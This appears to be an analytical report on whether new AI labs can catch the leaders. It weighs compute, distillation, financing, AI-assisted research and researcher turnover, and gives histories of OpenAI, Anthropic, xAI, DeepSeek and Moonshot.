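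Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the laws relating scale to performance, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These companies employed many of the field's researchers, so these advances could reflect the number and quality of their staff as much as their chips. Either way, a new lab is at a disadvantage, because it has fewer researchers and fewer chips.

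Copying works best when a rival's success shows that something is possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. The best-known was DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

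That tenfold difference is much less certain than it looks. OpenAI never published a figure for o1, so the estimate assumes that o1 started from the earlier model GPT-4o and that the additional training added little to the total. R1 matched o1 on only some tests. Both figures cover only the training of the models, so they leave out DeepSeek's earlier experiments and what OpenAI spent discovering that the method worked.

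Copying is also slow. A lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run, and in that time a leader whose compute grows fourfold a year would add 41%. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not saved them most of the cost of research. The leaders can also copy the labs behind them, especially those that publish their models and methods.

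The third way is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude.

How much distillation saves depends heavily on what we measure. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the results implied that distillation reduced the initial training needed several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and well over a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Broader evidence suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much data, but other improvements contributed,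 so distillation saved at most a factor of six. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

Distillation works less well as the student model shrinks. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A lab still has to do its own trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning on varied tasks. Leading labs can also withhold their best models, as Google partly did when it released Gemini 4 Argon first to selected users.

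Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably makes a tenfold gap several times smaller, and that the other two ways favour small labs little if at all. Together, it finds, the three are probably not enough for a small lab to compete at the very front. It stresses that the evidence is limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that could change this conclusion. The September index is consistent with Epoch's view, since two Chinese labs ranked fifth and sixth but neither was close to first.

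Even a partial saving in compute helps a lot if a lab is only trying to enter the top five. If distillation and copying let each chip do the work of four, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would start with the equivalent of two-fifths. To catch up in three years, it would then have to grow its compute 5.4-fold a year instead of 8.6-fold. The lower rate is slightly less than Anthropic achieved in 2025. But distillation can't put a lab ahead of the model it learns from, so it is more useful for reaching fifth place than for reaching first.

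### Ways to get compute

Owning chips is the cheapest way to use them over time. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and pays no profit margin to a cloud company. Epoch AI suggests that this may bring DeepMind's cost below $1 per H100-equivalent per hour, about half what Epoch assumes Anthropic paid in 2024. But Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $50 billion, so almost no startup can afford to own much. xAI, which built its own data centres, is the main exception.

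OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they use. They grew by renting it from cloud companies, some of which are also their investors. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment site inter.capital. Amazon provided $5 billion upfront, and the rest depends on milestones. Such a deal gives a lab access to chips long before it could afford to build data centres, but it ties the lab to one supplier and commits it to payments it can make only if sales keep growing.

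Anthropic also relies on other companies' credit to finance its infrastructure. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion investment in infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part, which will be repaid last. Another $15.2 billion is for data centres, and Google has promised to cover some of the rent if the company leasing them fails to pay.

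Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the leading labs soon. That conclusion rests mainly on one borrower, and on deals that lenders made before AI shares fell in the autumn. It is also weak evidence about new labs, because the lenders were counting on years of lease payments from a company with a leading model and fast-growing sales, and most neolabs have no sales. Borrowing of this kind therefore probably widens the gap between the leading labs and new ones. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a total about 13 times what Radical Ventures says all neolabs have raised, although Anthropic's total is committed spending over many years, not money raised.

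A new lab without revenue has a better chance of getting compute from a chipmaker that wants customers. But Nvidia has invested in many labs, including SSI and Thinking Machines, so its support does little to put any one of them ahead of the others. One such deal also isn't enough for long. Nvidia announced a tenfold increase in compute for SSI, but a lab that starts with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need almost that much growth every year for three years to catch up.

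Some labs rent directly from a rival. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The contract costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The actual price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks it may still be well above the usual rate.

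A startup would struggle to pay such prices, and a lab that depends on a rival for chips could lose them within three months, possibly during a training run. The deal also shows that compute tends to go to labs with paying customers, since SpaceXAI had built Colossus to train its own models but decided that part of it was worth more to a competitor.

### AI-assisted research

All these calculations assume that a chip produces about as much progress in one lab as in another. That could stop being true if the leading labs' models speed up those labs' research. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that if models could improve themselves even a little, only incumbents that made still larger investments would gain lasting advantages.

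The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which independently evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

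The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models reduces the figure to 1.4. Much of the data also concerns tasks with clear right answers. Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

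Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), however, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

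Anthropic and Google may differ, since Google was slow to work on coding agents. They also measured different things, and AI can make researchers much more productive without speeding up progress by as much. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies more than twice as much effective output per researcher, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if the figure is right, researchers who produce twice as many ideas still need compute to test them, which may be why Google saw no overall acceleration.

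New labs could fall further behind if only the leaders speed up. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. If the leaders now progress at 1.9 times the old rate and everyone else continues at the old rate, after a year that gap would equal almost 18 months of progress at the old rate. If the leaders progress at 1.4 times the old rate, it would be about 12 months.

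Other labs will probably progress too, because they can use the same AI tools, as Mirendil already does. But the leaders can use their strongest models before anyone else and can afford to run many more agents, and a newcomer can't buy these advantages as easily. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If research comes to depend on how many agents a lab can run, a lab with a tenth of the compute will be at a bigger disadvantage than it is now.

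So far the gap has not clearly widened. According to Epoch AI, the best model with freely downloadable weights in October 2026, from Z.AI, was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. This comparison covers only one kind of task. METR's estimate also implies that most of the speed-up from AI came in 2026, so the gap may not have had time to widen.

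## Researchers moving between labs

A new lab has to hire most of its experienced researchers from other labs. These researchers bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed and which ideas stopped helping at larger scale. Hiring has become a more important source of this knowledge because labs publish less. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced stricter internal review and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

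One hire can also lead to others. After John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on AlphaFold, soon followed.

Job changes may also reveal what insiders think of a lab, since an experienced researcher can judge its methods and staff better than most investors can. A move is most informative when the researcher takes a pay cut, because people may join mainly for the money once a lab pays extremely well or is about to list its shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about this, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

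### From universities to large companies

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough data on AI researchers' jobs. It matches academic authors to confidential US employment records. From 2001 to 2021, it follows 42,000 researchers whose main field was AI. Employers supply the employment records, so researchers stay in the data even if they stop publishing.

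The share of researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. After inflation, the pay needed to be in the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The gap grew from about $0.3 million to $1.5 million. The true gap is probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised stock options.

Researchers leaving universities for industry also became more likely to join large, old firms. In 2017, about 2.6% of university AI researchers under 40 moved to firms that were over 20 years old and had at least 1,000 staff, and another 2.6% moved to other firms. By 2021, the annual rate for large, old firms had risen to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms had not changed.

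A forecaster with these figures in 2021 would have picked companies like Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in the "other" group, but their combined staff of a few hundred was too small to affect an average across thousands of firms. The study also ends before ChatGPT and covers moves out of universities, not between labs. It is good evidence that a new lab has to compete with rising pay at large companies, but it can't show which new lab will succeed.

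Akcigit and colleagues also compared researchers who left for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers and earning 63% more than expected from the comparison. This supports the idea that much of what researchers learn in industry reaches other labs only when they change jobs.

### Retention and hiring at the leading labs

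The retention figures below come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees were still at a lab two years after joining. The other figures, reported by Nolan, come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

| Lab | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
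|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | Not given |

SignalFire's figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so they predate the extreme pay offers of 2025 and 2026. SignalFire's 2026 edition does not update them. The figures may also miss some departures, because people can be slow to update their LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new, although new labs are the ones a forecaster most needs to know about.

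Zeki's data are more recent but leave out managers and executives, and therefore many founders and team leaders. They cover only ten companies, so they miss at least 30 of the more than 40 neolabs that Radical Ventures counts.

The number of arrivals per departure depends on growth as well as on how many people leave. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction g in a year, and departures equal a fraction a of the starting staff, then

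arrivals ÷ departures = (g + a) ÷ a = 1 + g ÷ a

For Anthropic, a ratio of 22 and growth of 152% imply that about 7% leave each year. The same calculation gives about 21% for OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. SignalFire's retention figures imply annual departure rates of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI, so both data sets suggest that OpenAI loses people considerably faster.

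DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Slower hiring could explain much of the fall. If DeepMind's staff still grew by 27% a year, a ratio of 2 would mean that 27% left each year. If growth had slowed to 12%, the same ratio would mean that 12% left, which is about the rate SignalFire found earlier. The 2023 ratio may also be too high, because Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind that April and some transfers may have been counted as new hires.

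The number of DeepMind staff who specialize in language models and systems that handle several types of data probably rose, although Nolan also reports a net loss of these specialists. Nolan infers the loss from the fact that they made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. If two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Their share of the staff may still have fallen.

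SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, but it does not explain whether it adjusted for the labs' sizes. If one lab has 1,000 engineers and another has 125, and every engineer has a 4% chance of moving to the other lab, 40 people would go one way and five the other. That is a ratio of 8 to 1, even though neither lab is more attractive.

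These measures have a mixed record as predictors. Anthropic had the best of the figures SignalFire published in May 2025 and was joint first on the Intelligence Index by September 2026. But DeepMind had almost the same retention rate and was seventh. It then returned to the top three at the end of the quarter in which Zeki recorded its ratio of 2. Mistral was one of the two main gainers as DeepMind's share of research hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6%, but was still outside the top seven.

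### Counts of named moves

Journalists and software can also count moves reported in the news, but these counts are unreliable. Three automated searches by Keenable covered the same period, January 2025 to late August 2026, and got different results. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026) listed 68 moves, 47 of them involving Meta. Keenable's *Thinking Machines supplied the largest researcher corridor* (2026) listed 25, with OpenAI the most common destination. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) listed 14 and concluded that people were leaving the big labs for OpenAI and Anthropic. The list of 68 moves included 13 people who went from OpenAI to Meta, while the list of 25 included two.

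Even a careful count of press reports would overrepresent famous researchers. Suppose the press reports half of all moves by famous researchers and 1% of moves by everyone else. A lab that loses 10 famous researchers and 100 others will have about six reported departures. A lab that loses 2 famous researchers and 300 others will have about four, although it lost almost three times as many people. Neolabs are especially likely to look bad in such counts, because famous researchers make up much of their early staff.

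### Thinking Machines Lab, date by date

Departures from Thinking Machines Lab have received more publicity than those from any other neolab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched the lab in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers. Roughly two-thirds of the team had worked at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI tech chief launches AI startup, hires staff from ChatGPT maker*. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* names six cofounders: Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz.

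About 20 people who had worked at OpenAI chose to join Thinking Machines before it had a product, and they could bring OpenAI's methods with them. A forecaster could reasonably have taken this as a good sign for the lab. But SSI and Anthropic had also recruited from OpenAI, so the hires did little to distinguish Thinking Machines from its closest rivals.

Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025. Meta had reportedly tried to buy the whole company first and then offered him up to $1.5 billion over six years, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Meta called the figure "ridiculous", and Thinking Machines said he had left for personal reasons. If the offer was anywhere near that size, it would have tempted someone at a strong lab almost as much as someone at a weak one, so his departure is very weak evidence about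 the lab, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The departures of January 2026 were more worrying. On 14 January, OpenAI announced that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, were returning. Reports the next day named two more researchers who were leaving. Murati told staff that the lab had dismissed Zoph over his conduct. OpenAI said that it did not share her concerns and that Zoph had already told her he was thinking of leaving.

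Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, wrote that employees may have left because established labs could pay more cash and offer shares that employees could sell sooner, and because those labs had more chips and finished products. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff thought money mattered most, and suggested that OpenAI might also have wanted to disrupt the startup's fundraising. The researcher also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, but said the startup had since dealt with it.

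Researchers' reasons for leaving matter for a forecast. Leaving because the lab has too few chips or no clear plan is stronger evidence that it is in trouble than leaving for much higher pay. Departures for pay show that the lab will struggle to keep staff, but they are little evidence of the quality of its research. In January, the only account outsiders had to help them decide between these explanations was anonymous and secondhand.

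By April, nine founding members had left Thinking Machines Lab: five for Meta, three for OpenAI and one for xAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). The article says the lab had lost most of the team it was built around, but nine is less than a third of the 30 people at the launch. A summary of a TechCrunch story from the same month puts the number who went to Meta at seven, so even this closely watched count is uncertain.

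The lab had meanwhile grown to around 140 people, according to TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*. Its recruits from Meta included Soumith Chintala, a creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, who became chief technology officer. To grow from 30 to 140 while losing nine people, the lab must have hired at least 119, or about 13 for each known departure. That is well above OpenAI's ratio of 5.7, though some departures probably went unreported and some of the new staff were not researchers. Relying on the headlines in April would have made a forecaster much more pessimistic about the lab than relying on headcount.

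Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines at the end of July, citing her health, and OpenAI confirmed a day later that she was returning (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Her departure brought Thinking Machines' known losses to 10 founding members in 17 months, including four of the six cofounders.

SignalFire's retention rate for OpenAI is a rough benchmark. At that rate, about 7 of 30 people would leave in 17 months, and there would be a nearly 20% chance of 10 or more departures. If TechCrunch's higher count is right, 12 people left, and the chance of a loss that large is only about 5%. The chance of losing at least four of six cofounders is about 4%, and cofounders usually have more reason to stay than other employees. These calculations treat departures as independent, but colleagues often leave together, so large losses are more likely than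 the figures suggest. The turnover among cofounders was therefore unusual, but the loss from the wider founding team may not have been.

The first three cofounders to leave did not stay long at their next labs either.

| Cofounder | Left Thinking Machines | Next lab | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | Leaving Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, August 2026 |
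| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |

Metz moved to Meta seven months after returning to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Zoph became a vice president of research at DeepMind, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). Tulloch put off leaving Meta until it had launched its new Muse models and assistant, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

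These later moves are easier to explain by a market in which a few people can get an excellent offer every few months than by failing labs. If a cofounder's departure reliably signaled a failing lab, the moves would have been bad signs for OpenAI and Meta, which ranked second and third on the September index.

### Whether departures cause decline

Losing good researchers may cause a lab to fall behind, because departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. But researchers also leave labs that are already falling behind and join labs that are already doing well. A simple correlation between staff moves and success therefore can't show how much the moves affected the outcome.

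Some evidence suggests that success attracts staff. SignalFire suggests that engineers were drawn to Anthropic partly because its Claude models had become popular with developers. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that frustration over Google's position in the AI race was one reason people left. In both cases, the moves came after the model quality they might seem to predict.

A serious loss of staff does not always lead to decline. OpenAI led the field with GPT-4 two years after Anthropic's founders left, though it might have done even better if they had stayed.

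The most useful moves for forecasting are those researchers make before a lab has released a model or raised a very large sum, because the lab's success can't yet be attracting them. To test whether these moves predict success, someone would have to record the early hires of every new lab, including those that failed, and compare them with the labs' later ranks. Nobody has published such a study, and the existing data on retention and moves between labs start too late and cover too few new labs to support one.

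### Non-compete rules and separate hiring pools

Knowledge can move quickly between labs in California because the state does not enforce non-compete clauses. Someone can leave one lab and join a direct rival the same week. Employers there rely on trade secret claims instead. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios.

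British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is no broader than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. London-based DeepMind has used clauses that keep people from joining competitors for six to twelve months while it pays their full salary, according to The Next Web.

A year-long non-compete greatly reduces the value of what a researcher knows about current models. A year is longer than the average gap between the best Chinese and American models, so some of that knowledge may be out of date before the researcher can use it. General skill and judgement stay useful for longer. Non-competes also put new British labs at a disadvantage to Californian ones, because a British startup may have to wait months for its first senior hires. They may also make DeepMind's retention look better than it is, because people waiting out a non-compete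 may still list DeepMind as their employer.

Chinese labs are even harder to follow. Kahn and Goldman note that young Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do not compete with the leading Western labs for the same researchers. They give no figures, but DeepSeek's much lower pay makes this plausible. LinkedIn closed its Chinese service in 2023, so counts based on its profiles probably miss most moves between Chinese labs. A forecaster who tracked only moves by well-known researchers in California and London would have had no warning of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

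The Chinese and American pools of AI researchers overlap. Akcigit and colleagues found that 19% of AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born in China, up from 15% in the previous decade. Some could return to work for Chinese labs, but the American employment records would show only that they had left their jobs.

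## Histories of labs that rose

Five startups founded since 2015 have reached the top five: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot AI and probably, in early 2025, DeepSeek. Their histories show the order of events, which is mostly missing from the statistics on money, compute and staff. Only advantages that a lab had before its first leading model could have helped to produce that model.

OpenAI is the first case and the least typical, because in 2015 nobody sold large language models and a new lab had no leader to catch up with. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk started it with a small group of researchers, several of them from Google and leading universities. Donations were its main funding until July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became its main supplier of compute. OpenAI released GPT-3, the leading language model of its day, in mid-2020, four and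 a half years after the founding. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), GPT-3 earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, and by August 2026 it was over $40 billion. OpenAI's latest model ranked second on the Intelligence Index in November. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the company's stock market listing in 2027.

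### Anthropic

Several of Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3 together. According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela had been its vice president of safety and policy. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led research on how a model's performance improves with its size, data and compute. None of the other four labs began with a team that had so recently trained the world's best language model.

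The founders have also stayed in control. Seven of them share a class of stock that carries 50.1% of the votes, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Sources disagree about who the founders were. The list of seven from inter.capital leaves out Benjamin Mann, whom Contrary Research names as a co-founder.

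Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, with backers including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, according to Sacra. A second round brought in $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of that, roughly 70% of what Anthropic raised in its first two years, came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed seven months later. If the founders had asked a few months later, FTX could not have provided the money. A forecaster looking only at the founders' records could not have known that they would raise it in time.

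The large cloud companies invested next. Google invested about $300 million and announced a cloud partnership in February 2023, and Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion. By then Anthropic had a leading model. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 and first released Claude in March 2023, about two years after the company was founded. When Arena began publishing rankings that spring, Claude ranked second, behind GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus took first place a year later.

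Large revenue came later still. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), so they were only about $0.4 billion in 2024, when Claude first led Arena. Revenue has since helped keep Anthropic at the top, but it can't explain how the company got there.

Most of Anthropic's growth since then has come from business customers, and much of it from coding. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by late May 2026. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes the increase mainly to sales to companies and to Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. You and Bye put the run rate at $65 billion by the end of July. They suggest coding agents became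 good enough for a much wider range of work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

Coding's exact share of Anthropic's revenue is uncertain. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude Code has $2.5 billion of annual recurring revenue and 54% of the corporate market for coding tools. That revenue is only about 5% of Anthropic's run rate in May, so the figure is probably several months older. It also seems to exclude the usage fees that other companies pay Anthropic for coding tools that run on Claude.

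The growth changed Anthropic's finances within a year. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, twice its revenue of $1.16 billion. A year later it spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue of $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). It still made an operating loss of $693 million.

In December 2026 Anthropic has the top-ranked model and more money than any startup before it. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price that day, although US stock indexes were at seven-month lows.

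Anthropic's position is less secure than these figures suggest. Customers who pay by usage supplied 80% of first-half revenue, and many have made no long-term commitment, but Anthropic has promised to pay for compute years ahead. One equipment lease will cost about $25 billion a year for five years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter.

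### xAI

Elon Musk registered xAI in March 2023 and introduced it in July with 11 co-founders. They included Igor Babuschkin from DeepMind, Christian Szegedy from Google, Greg Yang from Microsoft and Jimmy Ba from the University of Toronto. Judging by credentials, the research team was as strong as Anthropic's, but its members came from many employers and had not built a leading model together.

xAI's first funding, about $135 million according to a December 2023 filing, was modest for a company owned by one of the world's richest people. In May 2024 it raised $6 billion, although its Grok models were still well behind the leading ones. Few founders other than Musk could have raised that much with so little to show investors.

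xAI is best known for how fast it built its own data centre. It turned a disused factory in Memphis into Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in what the company says was 122 days, using gas turbines while it waited for enough power from the grid. It says it doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. But its first leading model did not depend on Colossus. Musk said that xAI trained Grok-2 on about 24,000 H100s rented from Oracle, and Epoch AI confirms that Oracle was a cloud partner at least through 2024. Grok-2 was near the top of Arena in August 2024, 17 months after the founding. Grok-3, which xAI did train on Colossus, took first place in February 2025. Rented chips were therefore enough to get xAI into the top five, and the data centre probably helped it to reach first.

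xAI had 12 founders, counting Musk, and half had left by mid-February 2026, about two weeks after SpaceX announced that it was buying the company. Only one, Kyle Kosic, left before Grok-2 came out. xAI shows that a lab can stay in the top five while losing founders, at least for a year or two. The departures from Thinking Machines raise the question of whether a lab can reach the top five after losing most of its founders, and xAI's history is not evidence that it can.

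xAI's revenue came from subscriptions, from fees for using its models, and from advertising on the social network X, with which it merged in 2025. Since May 2026 the largest source has probably been a competitor. Anthropic's contract for capacity in the Colossus data centres is worth $15 billion a year, more than three times what Anthropic itself earned in 2025.

The company, now called SpaceXAI, was fourth on the Intelligence Index in September and has probably slipped to fifth since Google's recovery. It rents out chips but still appears to be competing. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Epoch AI reports a plan to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch's central estimate of all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

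### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. The fund built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Liang founded DeepSeek in July 2023 with High-Flyer's money and chips, so the new lab didn't need venture capital or a cloud partner.

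This was a lot of compute for a new lab but very little compared with the leaders. An A100 does roughly a third of the work of an H100, so the cluster equaled about 3,200 H100s, or 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. DeepSeek later bought more. It reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, but that figure covers only one training run. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation. If that estimate is right, DeepSeek had far more compute than the V3 run suggests.

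DeepSeek's early staff are the strongest counterexample to the idea that a new lab must hire from the leaders. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. These researchers could learn a great deal from published papers and from models with downloadable weights. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of also training on Claude's answers.

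DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 18 months after the lab was founded, and the model probably put it in the top five. The lab has since slipped to sixth on Arena in March 2026 and out of the top seven on the Intelligence Index in September. It sells access to its models cheaply and lets anyone download them. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, with a reported valuation of $74 billion. Investors now value the lab much more highly than they did when R1 came out.

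### Moonshot AI

Moonshot's history is closer to an American startup's. Yang Zhilin founded it in March 2023 with fellow graduates of Tsinghua University. He had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and done research with Google and Meta as a student. He was a lead author of Transformer-XL and XLNet, two well-known language models from 2019, and had co-founded another AI company before Moonshot.

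Chinese venture funds provided Moonshot's first money. In February 2024 the company raised more than $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba, which reportedly paid for part of its stake in cloud-computing credits. This gave Moonshot a large supply of compute within a year of its founding, much sooner than Anthropic had a comparable cloud partner. Like its Chinese rivals, Moonshot still depends on American chips. Epoch AI studied more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese companies and found that they relied on Nvidia but were exploring domestic alternatives.

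Moonshot rose unevenly. Its Kimi chatbot, released in October 2023, became popular in China because it could read very long documents. Kimi lost ground after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, and Moonshot cut its advertising. The company released Kimi K2 with downloadable weights in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026. In September 2026, about three and a half years after it was founded, Moonshot was fifth on the Intelligence Index. K2 may have briefly put Moonshot in the top five before then, since the model ranked well on Arena in the summer of 2025.

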